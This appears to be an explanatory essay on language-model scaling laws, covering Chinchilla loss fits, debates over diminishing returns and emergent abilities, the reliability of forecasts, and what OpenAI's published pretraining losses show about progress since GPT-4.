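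So the forecast depends heavily on E. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of the reducible loss they calculate for Chinchilla. They could also read each loss from the colors only to within about 0.01. But their fit resolves an inconsistency in the original paper. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while their other two methods supported the ratio of 20 that they used for Chinchilla. The corrected formula gives about 20.

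Because loss is a logarithm averaged over tokens, this 6% fall of 0.123 means that the larger model gives the correct next token about 13% more probability on average (as a geometric mean). These factors multiply over a passage. For 100 tokens of typical text, the larger model would give the actual wording about 200,000 times as much probability as Chinchilla did, or about 6,000 times as much using the replication's constants. Whether users would notice depends on how loss relates to ability, which is the next premise of the argument.

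### Steady gains and diminishing returns

Charts of scaling laws usually have logarithmic axes, on which a power law is a straight line and progress looks steady. *Scaling Laws for LLMs* redraws the 2020 curves on linear axes, where the loss drops steeply at first and then levels off.

The philosopher Toby Ord bases an argument on this contrast in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, January 2025). He takes the 2020 law for compute and defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required rose with the twentieth power of the quality they wanted. Ord argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each level of accuracy but haven't changed how steeply that requirement rises. He concludes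 that the laws are proof of "poor but predictable scaling." He told 80,000 Hours that developers had already used a million times as much compute to halve the error, and that they might manage it once more, but a third halving would probably be out of reach.

The million-fold figure comes from a law with no irreducible loss. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit such a law find an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. In the Chinchilla law, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of about 0.154 if the developer divides compute optimally. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 90 times the compute, or about 50 times using the replication's constants. On this view, Ord is measuring progress toward a total loss of zero, which no model could reach.

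Ord also thinks the Chinchilla results make the outlook for scaling worse, because the curve of loss against compute bends upward from a straight line even on logarithmic axes. An irreducible loss E would produce that bend by itself, since the total loss levels off near E while the reducible part keeps shrinking at the same rate.

This reply weakens Ord's number more than his conclusion. If every hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, the first three such increases after Chinchilla lower total loss by about 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03. The claim that scaling still has large gains ahead would therefore be false if it were about the absolute fall in loss. It can be true only if later reductions are worth more to users than earlier ones of the same size.

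Others object that diminishing returns were never in dispute. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short post on Gwern's website, suggests using the phrase only when results are worse than the known power law predicts. By that standard, a straight line on logarithmic axes does not count as diminishing returns, however shallow it is. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) similarly attributes the influence of the 2020 paper to the range over which its laws hold, rather than to the size of the exponents. A company that can predict the result of an expensive training run from cheap ones takes much less risk in paying for it.

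Another reply, from Lu (2026) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, is that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of work that leaves out most details of how machines perform it. The same number of operations can become cheaper as chips and software improve, so a hundredfold increase in operations need not mean a hundredfold increase in spending.

Ord accepts much of this. He resolves the paradox by arguing that AI companies had a lot of room to increase their spending and that the benefits might be enormous. If AI could replace more than half of human labor, even a very inefficient way of building it might be a good investment. Financial returns might also rise much faster than accuracy, in which case the returns from each model could fund the next until power, chips or data ran out. Ord and his critics largely agree about the shape of the curve, but they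 differ over whether to judge it by the technical improvement per unit of compute or by the value of the resulting models.

### Extending a fit beyond its data

Weng's *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* describes scaling laws as fundamentally about dividing compute between parameters and data. Using them to forecast the loss of a much larger model is more demanding.

The best-known successful forecast of loss is OpenAI's for GPT-4. As *Logarithmic-time Schedules* recounts, OpenAI fitted a power law plus an irreducible loss to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal codebase. This is strong evidence that loss can remain predictable over a very large increase in compute. But it is one case, OpenAI did not publish the constants, and a company has little reason to publicize a forecast that failed.

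Independent tests have had mixed results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested formulas on Pythia, a family of openly released models. A power law without an irreducible loss predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model, an error four times as large as the gain from the hundredfold step above. Adding an irreducible loss cut the average error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22% to 6% for one version of Pythia and to 10% for another.

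Forecast errors grow with distance because a small mistake in the slope of a line matters more the further the line is extended. If the exponent for reducible loss is wrong by 0.01, the forecast is off by about 5% after a hundredfold increase in compute and about 10% after a ten-thousandfold increase. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that having to estimate the irreducible loss as well adds further uncertainty, because a low irreducible loss with a gentle slope can fit the data almost as well as a higher one with a steeper slope. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that measurement errors distort the fit most at the two ends of the fitted range, while an error in the middle hardly affects the slope. The largest run, which is also the most expensive, is therefore one of the most important to measure correctly.

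The conclusions also depend on how the formula is fitted. The standard procedure for fitting the Chinchilla formula's five constants runs a search from each of 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the choice of starting points is "entirely heuristic." *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) found that scaling studies differ in their equations, training setups and optimization methods, each of which can affect the conclusions.

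Reported uncertainties can also be misleading. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponent for the optimal number of parameters a range of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues say that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and that Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. Under the corrected fit, the best ratio for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could be anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

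### What has to stay the same, and what has to work

A scaling law describes how loss changes with scale under one training recipe. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla law assumes well-tuned settings at every size and doesn't predict the loss of a badly tuned run. The law also assumes the same kind of data throughout. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality text. If a developer doubles its compute and also changes its data, it can't attribute the change in loss to scale alone.

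Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent. They also tested their models on kinds of text that they had not used for training, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell along with the loss on the original data.

A law can only be fitted once scaling works, and getting that far takes a good deal of engineering. Several conditions have to hold together:

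- **Objective:** The training objective must keep rewarding a closer match to the data. Next-token prediction does this well, because a model can lower its average loss only by giving more accurate probabilities.
- **Data:** The text needs patterns of many degrees of difficulty and rarity. If the patterns are too simple, a small model learns them all, and if the rest is noise, a larger model finds nothing more to learn.
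- **Architecture:** The network must be able to represent those patterns, and the signals that pass through its layers must neither explode nor fade away as it grows.
- **Optimizer:** It must stay stable and keep making progress in very large networks. Basic gradient descent does poorly here, which is one reason developers use more elaborate optimizers such as Adam.
- **Systems:** Thousands of chips have to work together without hidden faults. For example, a bug might leak a trace of the next token into the model's input. A small model may be unable to exploit the leak, while a large one learns to rely on it and then fails when it has to write text of its own.

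These conditions make a disappointing run harder to interpret. The loss might be higher than predicted because the scaling law no longer holds, or because of a bad setting or a bug that appears only at the new size. An outsider usually can't tell which. A good result is easier to interpret, because a faulty setup is unlikely to match the predicted loss by accident.

### The newest fits

The most detailed published fit of 2026 comes from Meta. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on two large sets of training runs, the existing Farseer set of 404 runs and the paper's own SK-Grid set of 134. The researchers fitted the formula to part of each set, then used it to predict the loss of a few runs with both more parameters and more data than any in the fit.

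| | Farseer | SK-Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million to 6.4 billion | 134 million to 4.9 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 billion to 512 billion | 316 million to 316 billion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 4.1 × 10²¹ | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ to 9.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla formula, error within the fitted range | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Chinchilla formula, error on the larger runs | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Skaling formula, error on the larger runs | 2.3% | 0.7% |

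An error of 2.5% or 5.2% could hide much of the gain a developer hopes to predict, because 100 times Chinchilla's compute is forecast to reduce the total loss by only 4% to 6%. The larger runs in SK-Grid used only about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid.

The Chinchilla formula did worst on models with very little or very much data for their size. It treats parameters and data as separate contributions, but the runs showed that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects combined. Videau and colleagues' formula allows for this with one extra exponent, k:

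L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E.

The new formula is the same as the Chinchilla law when k is 1. It greatly improves the predictions for SK-Grid but barely changes those for the larger Farseer runs. At the scale of frontier models, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs by a factor of 100 between the two formulas. Companies usually avoid part of this problem by keeping the ratio fixed and fitting loss to compute alone.

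Other 2026 fits gave similar results. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), from a European project to build open models, found that the Skaling formula predicted the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model more accurately than the Chinchilla formula. *Complex KDA* (2026) fitted a similar formula to newer architectures that replace some or all of the transformer's attention with a cheaper mechanism. The formula predicted the largest run well for each architecture. But using a lower irreducible loss from another study also changed the exponents, and the researchers warned that larger experiments could change the fit noticeably.

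In all of these formulas, loss keeps falling as parameters and data grow together. The departures from the Chinchilla law concern how quickly it falls and don't indicate a size at which improvement stops. But the runs behind them are small by current standards. The largest run in the main Farseer set used less than 1% of the compute used to train Chinchilla, a model from 2022. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 64 times the largest amount in Farseer. For models of that size, direct measurements such as OpenAI's published losses are better evidence than extrapolations from these fits.

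## Whether lower prediction error brings new abilities

Under the formulas fitted to Chinchilla, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers total loss by only 4% to 6%. The argument for large gains rests on the assumption that such reductions let a model do more for its users. Early support for that assumption came from tasks on which small models failed completely and larger ones suddenly succeeded.

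### Sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of these cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In a typical case, scores stay near random guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute and then climb steeply. GPT-3, for example, could add and subtract three-digit numbers only in versions with at least 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit numbers only in the full 175-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

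The Word in Context test bears directly on the dispute between scaling and new methods. In it, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also failed. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with much the same design as GPT-3 but about eight times the training compute.

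Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better data or training can produce it in smaller models. They also listed dozens of tasks on which even the largest models of 2022 did no better than chance. An optimist could expect larger models to solve these next, but the scores didn't show which ones, or when.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose the task is a sum with a five-digit answer, each digit is one token, and the model gets credit only if all five are right. In the invented figures below, each model is ten times larger than the last and has half the loss on each digit. The probability of a correct digit is e^(−loss), and if the digits are independent, the probability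 of a correct answer is the fifth power of that.

| Relative size | Loss per digit | Chance each digit is right | Average wrong digits | Chance the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 78% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily as models get larger, starting with the smallest. But on a test of 50 sums, the smallest model would probably get none right and the next smallest about one, so a tester might conclude that neither can add.

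Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of correct answers, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-bench, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image models, where nobody had reported this, by choosing a strict enough measure.

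Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved with scale even while the scores stayed flat. They considered the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where no answer is partly correct. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because a model gets no credit until it ranks the correct option first. For LaMDA, a Google model, the jumps on such tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

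The jump can be important even if it depends on the choice of measure. Someone who needs a correct invoice total gains little when a model goes from four wrong digits to two, but a lot when it starts getting whole totals right, so the strict score is the relevant one for them. Schaeffer and colleagues add that a developer may be able to predict the improvement by using a finer measure than the final score.

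### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in ability as the loss fell, rather than as models grew. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They trained the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them about every 43 billion tokens.

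Models with equal loss got nearly equal scores, regardless of their size or how long they were trained. On eight of the datasets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, scores were no better than random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they rose.

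The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced exam accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct choice. The Brier score supports them less clearly because it had already begun to improve before the threshold, although they argue that a better Brier score need not mean a better grasp of the task. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. OpenAI's 2026 post also matches abilities to levels of loss, but for the company's own models and data.

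Other research suggests that scoring explains only some of the jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined addition models that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. It reports that the results fell into two separate clusters, even when measured on a continuous scale by the highest loss on any token of the answer. If large models behave the same way, a company that can afford only one very large run can't tell beforehand which cluster the resulting model will fall into.

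Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that a flat score can hide two opposite trends. As models grew, they got worse at the hard questions before getting better, while on easy questions they improved, slipped back and then improved steadily. These trends canceled out at first, and the overall score rose sharply only when performance on the easy questions began to improve steadily. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict the scale at which the sharp rise will begin. A flat average is therefore poor evidence that scale isn't helping.

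### Forecasting scores

A developer planning a larger run would like to know its scores in advance. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report some success at this. At Apple, they trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, one formula fitted them all:

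−log Q = A / C^α.

Q is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Predicting scores directly from compute worked better than predicting the loss and then converting it into a score, which adds the errors of both steps.

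However, Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit, because those scores were too noisy. The formula can therefore extend a rise that has already begun, but it can't be used to predict when a model will start to score above chance. A factor of 6.7 is also far less than the hundredfold increase in the gains claim, and the largest runs used less than a tenth of Chinchilla's compute. OpenAI had made a forecast over a larger increase, predicting GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, but on individual problems a larger model sometimes did worse than a smaller one.

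Results are less encouraging across a wider range of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalyzed models from two earlier projects and found no predictable relationship between loss and score in most cases, even with the same training and validation data. Some scores rose and fell, some had no trend and some jumped. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which has the same lead author, reports that as few as 39% of the tasks scaled reliably.

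Part of the disorder may come from poorly tuned small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with different settings, such as the learning rate. It found no scaling law even for the loss when it tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but could fit an accurate one with 256. Few developers search so thoroughly, and any irregularity in the loss also affects scores, which have further irregularities of their own. Krajewski and colleagues used a single, carefully tuned recipe, which may explain much of their better result.

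Researchers also disagree about whether loss determines ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures and tokenizers differ. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models with almost identical loss differed substantially in task performance. Average loss is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to ability.

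An average also doesn't show which tokens the model has learned to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a separate network to forecast task scores from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that the loss of chemical language models kept falling as the researchers added parameters, data or compute, but the benefit varied widely from task to task. General text is much more varied than chemical data, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that the link between loss and usefulness can be weak.

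### The case for disappointment

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepted more of the case for scaling than most skeptics do. He agreed that loss would keep falling, and that a model which had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of human abilities. But he doubted that abilities would improve fast enough as loss fell. Each tenfold increase in compute might make a model only slightly smarter, or the abilities people most want might appear only when loss is very close to its irreducible level, which no affordable training run would reach.

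Believers in scaling pointed to the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but nostalgebraist thought nobody had measured it properly. OpenAI tested GPT-3 by putting solved examples in its prompt. On most tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. Either prompting failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added surprisingly little.

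Prompted tests also require a model both to do the task and to work out which task the tester wants. The pseudonymous researcher janus had found that when GPT-3 failed to translate a French sentence, it often returned a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. Examples in the prompt helped mainly by making clear that the tester wanted a translation. In his own test, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models a list of US presidents to continue. The smaller models rarely ranked the right name first, but it was often among their ten most likely guesses. OpenAI had described this kind of knowledge as arriving in stages.

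He concluded that larger models mostly make existing strengths more dependable, and predicted that their successors would be highly useful but "banal," and would show little abstract reasoning. When he published the draft in November 2021, he said that he no longer fully endorsed it and that early results from BIG-bench showed sudden improvement on some tasks at around 100 billion parameters.

AI systems have since learned to write mathematical proofs and large programs, so the forecast about reasoning was wrong about the products people use. It is less clear whether it was wrong about pretraining, because developers used reinforcement learning to train those systems to reason at length. Their success doesn't show how far lower loss alone would have taken them.

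### How small gains compound

Larger models might make new tasks possible just by making fewer mistakes. In a comment on the essay by nostalgebraist, janus described a task that takes 100 tokens, where a single wrong token can ruin the result. A model that gets 90% of the tokens right will almost never succeed. At 99%, it succeeds more than a third of the time, and at 99.9%, about nine times in ten.

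If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finishing n steps is p^n. A model then has an even chance of finishing ln 0.5 / ln p steps, or roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p.

| Success per step | Steps with an even chance of success | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% | 8% |
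| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 61% |

Raising a model's reliability on each step from 99% to 99.5% would hardly change its score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can manage. nostalgebraist replied that he hadn't considered this argument before, and that it matters most when reliability is passing through the right range for the task. He suggested that ordinary prose improves smoothly with scale partly because even small models nearly always choose an acceptable next word.

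The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and that mistakes are independent, which is rarely true. One error often leads to more because the model builds on a wrong intermediate result, but a model that checks its work can also find a mistake and recover. Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds on 99.9% of steps in half its tasks and 98.1% in the other half. Its average is 99%, so the formula predicts that it would finish 5% of 300-step tasks. It would actually finish about 37%, nearly all of them in the easier half.

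The formula works fairly well for short sums. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that digits aren't independent, but they found that GPT-3's accuracy fell roughly as the formula predicts when the answers got longer.

A single error rate seems to describe longer tasks less well. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, about 2.5 times as long. If the risk of failure were constant and independent, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time should have grown by the same factor, but it grew by a factor of only about 1.4. The uncertainty at these lengths is large.

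Compounding also doesn't mean that progress takes little compute. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, halving the error rate would take about 90 times the pretraining compute, based on the Chinchilla constants. Anthropic very probably did not increase compute that much between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Either errors on tasks fall much faster than the loss does, or most of the gain between those models came from something else, such as post-training.

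### When the data don't contain the skill

Lower loss means a model predicts its training data better, and those data may have little to do with what users want. The first large collections of web text were useful because developers could get them. While models were weak, better prediction of the web improved their grammar, arithmetic and code together. A stronger model has already learned the common patterns, and much of what remains may be forum slang, celebrity gossip and the habits of individual writers, while research mathematics may be only a tiny part.

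Learning a rare skill has little effect on the average loss. If one token in 100,000 depended on some piece of advanced mathematics, and learning it raised the model's probability for those tokens from 10% to 90%, the loss would fall by 2.2 / 100,000, or about 0.00002. The hundredfold increase in Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by about 0.12, several thousand times as much. A model could therefore get much better at predicting the web without learning the mathematics, and it could also learn the mathematics with no visible change in its loss.

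The obstacle is that material such as mathematics textbooks is rare, not that humans find it difficult. A good model can often predict such a textbook more easily than a stranger's blog, because the argument constrains what comes next. On this view, more scale should still help with rare skills, but the benefit per unit of compute could become very small.

Developers can respond by changing the data, as they already do when they pay experts to write out solutions. If they raised the share of those tokens from one in 100,000 to one in 100, learning the skill would lower the average loss by 0.022, a thousand times as much as before. Changing the data is a good answer to the claim that pretraining can't teach rare skills, and it may explain why some small recent models outperform much larger old ones.

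Part of the improvement comes from a change in the training recipe, and that part doesn't support the claim that scaling still has large gains ahead, however valuable it is to users. Someone also has to decide which skills matter and find or produce enough examples of them, which is hardest for work that few people can do.

If the data are held fixed, a model with lower loss will probably do better on most tasks that its data cover well, and some long tasks may become practical for the first time. A company planning a training run a hundred times larger can reasonably expect these gains, and can forecast some of the scores that are already rising. It may have to train the larger model to find out whether performance will improve on tasks where its present models still do no better than chance.

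## What the models trained since GPT-4 show

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Its reception convinced many people that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published at the end of 2026 show that pretraining kept improving afterward, but they are much weaker evidence that larger runs caused the improvement.

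### The apparent stall

Doubts about scaling pretraining began before GPT-4.5. In the autumn of 2024, headlines declared scaling dead because AI companies were reportedly getting too little in return for larger pretraining runs, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), a paper on AI law, said that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" just as governments were preparing laws that assumed larger runs would produce more advanced AI.

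These reports left it unclear what had gone wrong. If loss had stopped following the scaling laws, the premise that loss keeps falling with scale would be in doubt. If loss had fallen as predicted but the models were hardly more useful, the problem would be the assumption that lower loss brings greater ability. A company could also have obtained the gains it expected and decided they weren't worth the money.

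GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the reports. OpenAI called it "the next step in scaling the unsupervised learning paradigm", meaning pretraining. But the blogger tmychow recounts in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that the launch video itself showed only small improvements over GPT-4o, and that the model did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model about 50 times cheaper. A month and a half later, OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at the research organization Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

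Outsiders have to estimate the size of these runs. For GPT-4, tmychow compares three methods:

- **Parameters and tokens:** Reports gave GPT-4 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. The formula C = 6ND then gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **Chips and time:** Other reports described 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for three months at about a third of their maximum speed, which gives 2.0 × 10²⁵.
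- **The usual step between generations:** GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and a hundredfold increase gives 3 × 10²⁵.

The post estimates that GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁶. A similar increase would have taken GPT-5 to about 10²⁷. But Epoch estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier main GPT release had been much larger than the one before.

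GPT-4.5 also seemed less impressive because OpenAI had already released several improved models since GPT-4, so users never saw the whole improvement at once. Anthropic later scored OpenAI's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the scores as 127 for GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, but the reasoning model o1 was already available and scored higher.

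### Why the runs stopped growing

One explanation is that ten times the compute improved models less than it used to. The comparison with Claude 3.6 Sonnet fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because the two companies used different data and post-training. With those differences, a smaller model can beat a larger one even if both companies would gain as much as ever from a larger training run.

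Another explanation is that post-training had become a way to improve a model with less compute. According to tmychow, GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 but did as well or better. Their developers had used higher-quality data at the end of pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on synthetic examples and on human and AI feedback. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought later brought much larger improvements in o1 and o3. A company with limited chips would naturally use them for post-training first.

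Chips were scarce. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. The company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. You told Transformer that devoting so many to one run "would be pretty irresponsible". Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, likewise thought the scaling of pretraining was only paused until the easy improvements in reasoning ran out.

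Serving costs also favor small models, since compute per token grows in proportion to model size. This argument is weaker for reasoning models, because they generate so many tokens. If a small model uses 8,000 tokens to reach an answer that a model eight times larger reaches in 1,000, both use the same compute. For this reason, tmychow expected companies to return to larger models eventually.

These explanations can all be true at once, and each would lead a company to make GPT-5 smaller. But only a fall in returns would count against the claim that scaling pretraining still has large gains ahead. If the reason was that post-training was a better investment in 2025, or that large models were expensive to serve, a larger run with the same recipe could still have produced the usual improvement.

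### Comparing models that differ mainly in size

The ideal test of whether returns had fallen would compare several models that differ only in pretraining compute. Meta came close to providing them in 2024, when it released eight text-only Llama 3 models in eight months, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. tmychow assumes that Meta's methods improved little in that time, fits a trend to the models' benchmark scores against their pretraining compute, and extends it to GPT-4.5's estimated compute. GPT-4.5 scored about on the trend or slightly above it.

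The post's second calculation starts from GPT-4's performance. Since GPT-4.5 came out two years later, it should also have benefited from better recipes. If these made compute four times as effective each year, they would have made it 16 times as effective over two years. Combined with the tenfold increase in compute, that would have given GPT-4.5 160 times GPT-4's effective compute. The predicted scores are very similar.

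Several things weaken this comparison. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate bigger ones, so they perform better than their own training compute would suggest. One of the 70-billion-parameter models differs from its predecessor mainly in post-training. The largest Llama 3 model used roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the trend also has to be extrapolated to about six times that compute. OpenAI's post-training in 2025 was probably better than Meta's in 2024, which would raise GPT-4.5's scores and could hide a disappointing base model.

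Still, the Llama comparison undermines the usual argument from GPT-4.5's reception. People judged the model against GPT-4o and the reasoning models, which had benefited from other improvements. Its scores were in line with what extra pretraining had done for Llama 3.

### Large runs at other companies

Companies that kept building very large models had mixed results. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, according to Transformer, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result" while its rivals invested in better algorithms. Some people believed xAI had completed a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but other estimates were closer to 10²⁶. In April 2025, Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a model larger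 than its biggest Llama 3, and then postponed its release.

Grok 4 and Behemoth show that size doesn't make up for a weaker training recipe. But nobody outside the companies can compare either model with a smaller one built in the same way, so these cases don't show what a larger run adds when the recipe stays the same.

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, by contrast, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote on X that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any his team had seen, and that he saw no sign of a limit. He credited better pretraining and post-training. His post is direct testimony that pretraining was still improving at Google, though he had an interest in saying so. But he gave no figure for training compute, and a team can improve pretraining without making the run larger.

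### OpenAI's loss series

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, which outsiders had never seen. The company measured them on code from its own codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. Without a fixed test set, the code might have become easier to predict over the years.

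In the table, the first two losses come from OpenAI's post, and 机器之心 gives the others. The perplexities follow from the losses.

| Base model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

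The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the main exception, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. He thinks that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

However, a chart of loss doesn't show all the progress made during the flat stretch. If GPT-4o was several times smaller than GPT-4, OpenAI had learned to reach the same loss with a much cheaper model, and chose to use that improvement to cut costs rather than lower the loss further.

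From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.15, or 16%. Astra therefore gives the correct next token about 16% more probability on average than GPT-4 did. Over a typical 100-token stretch of OpenAI's code, it gives the actual text about three million times as much probability.

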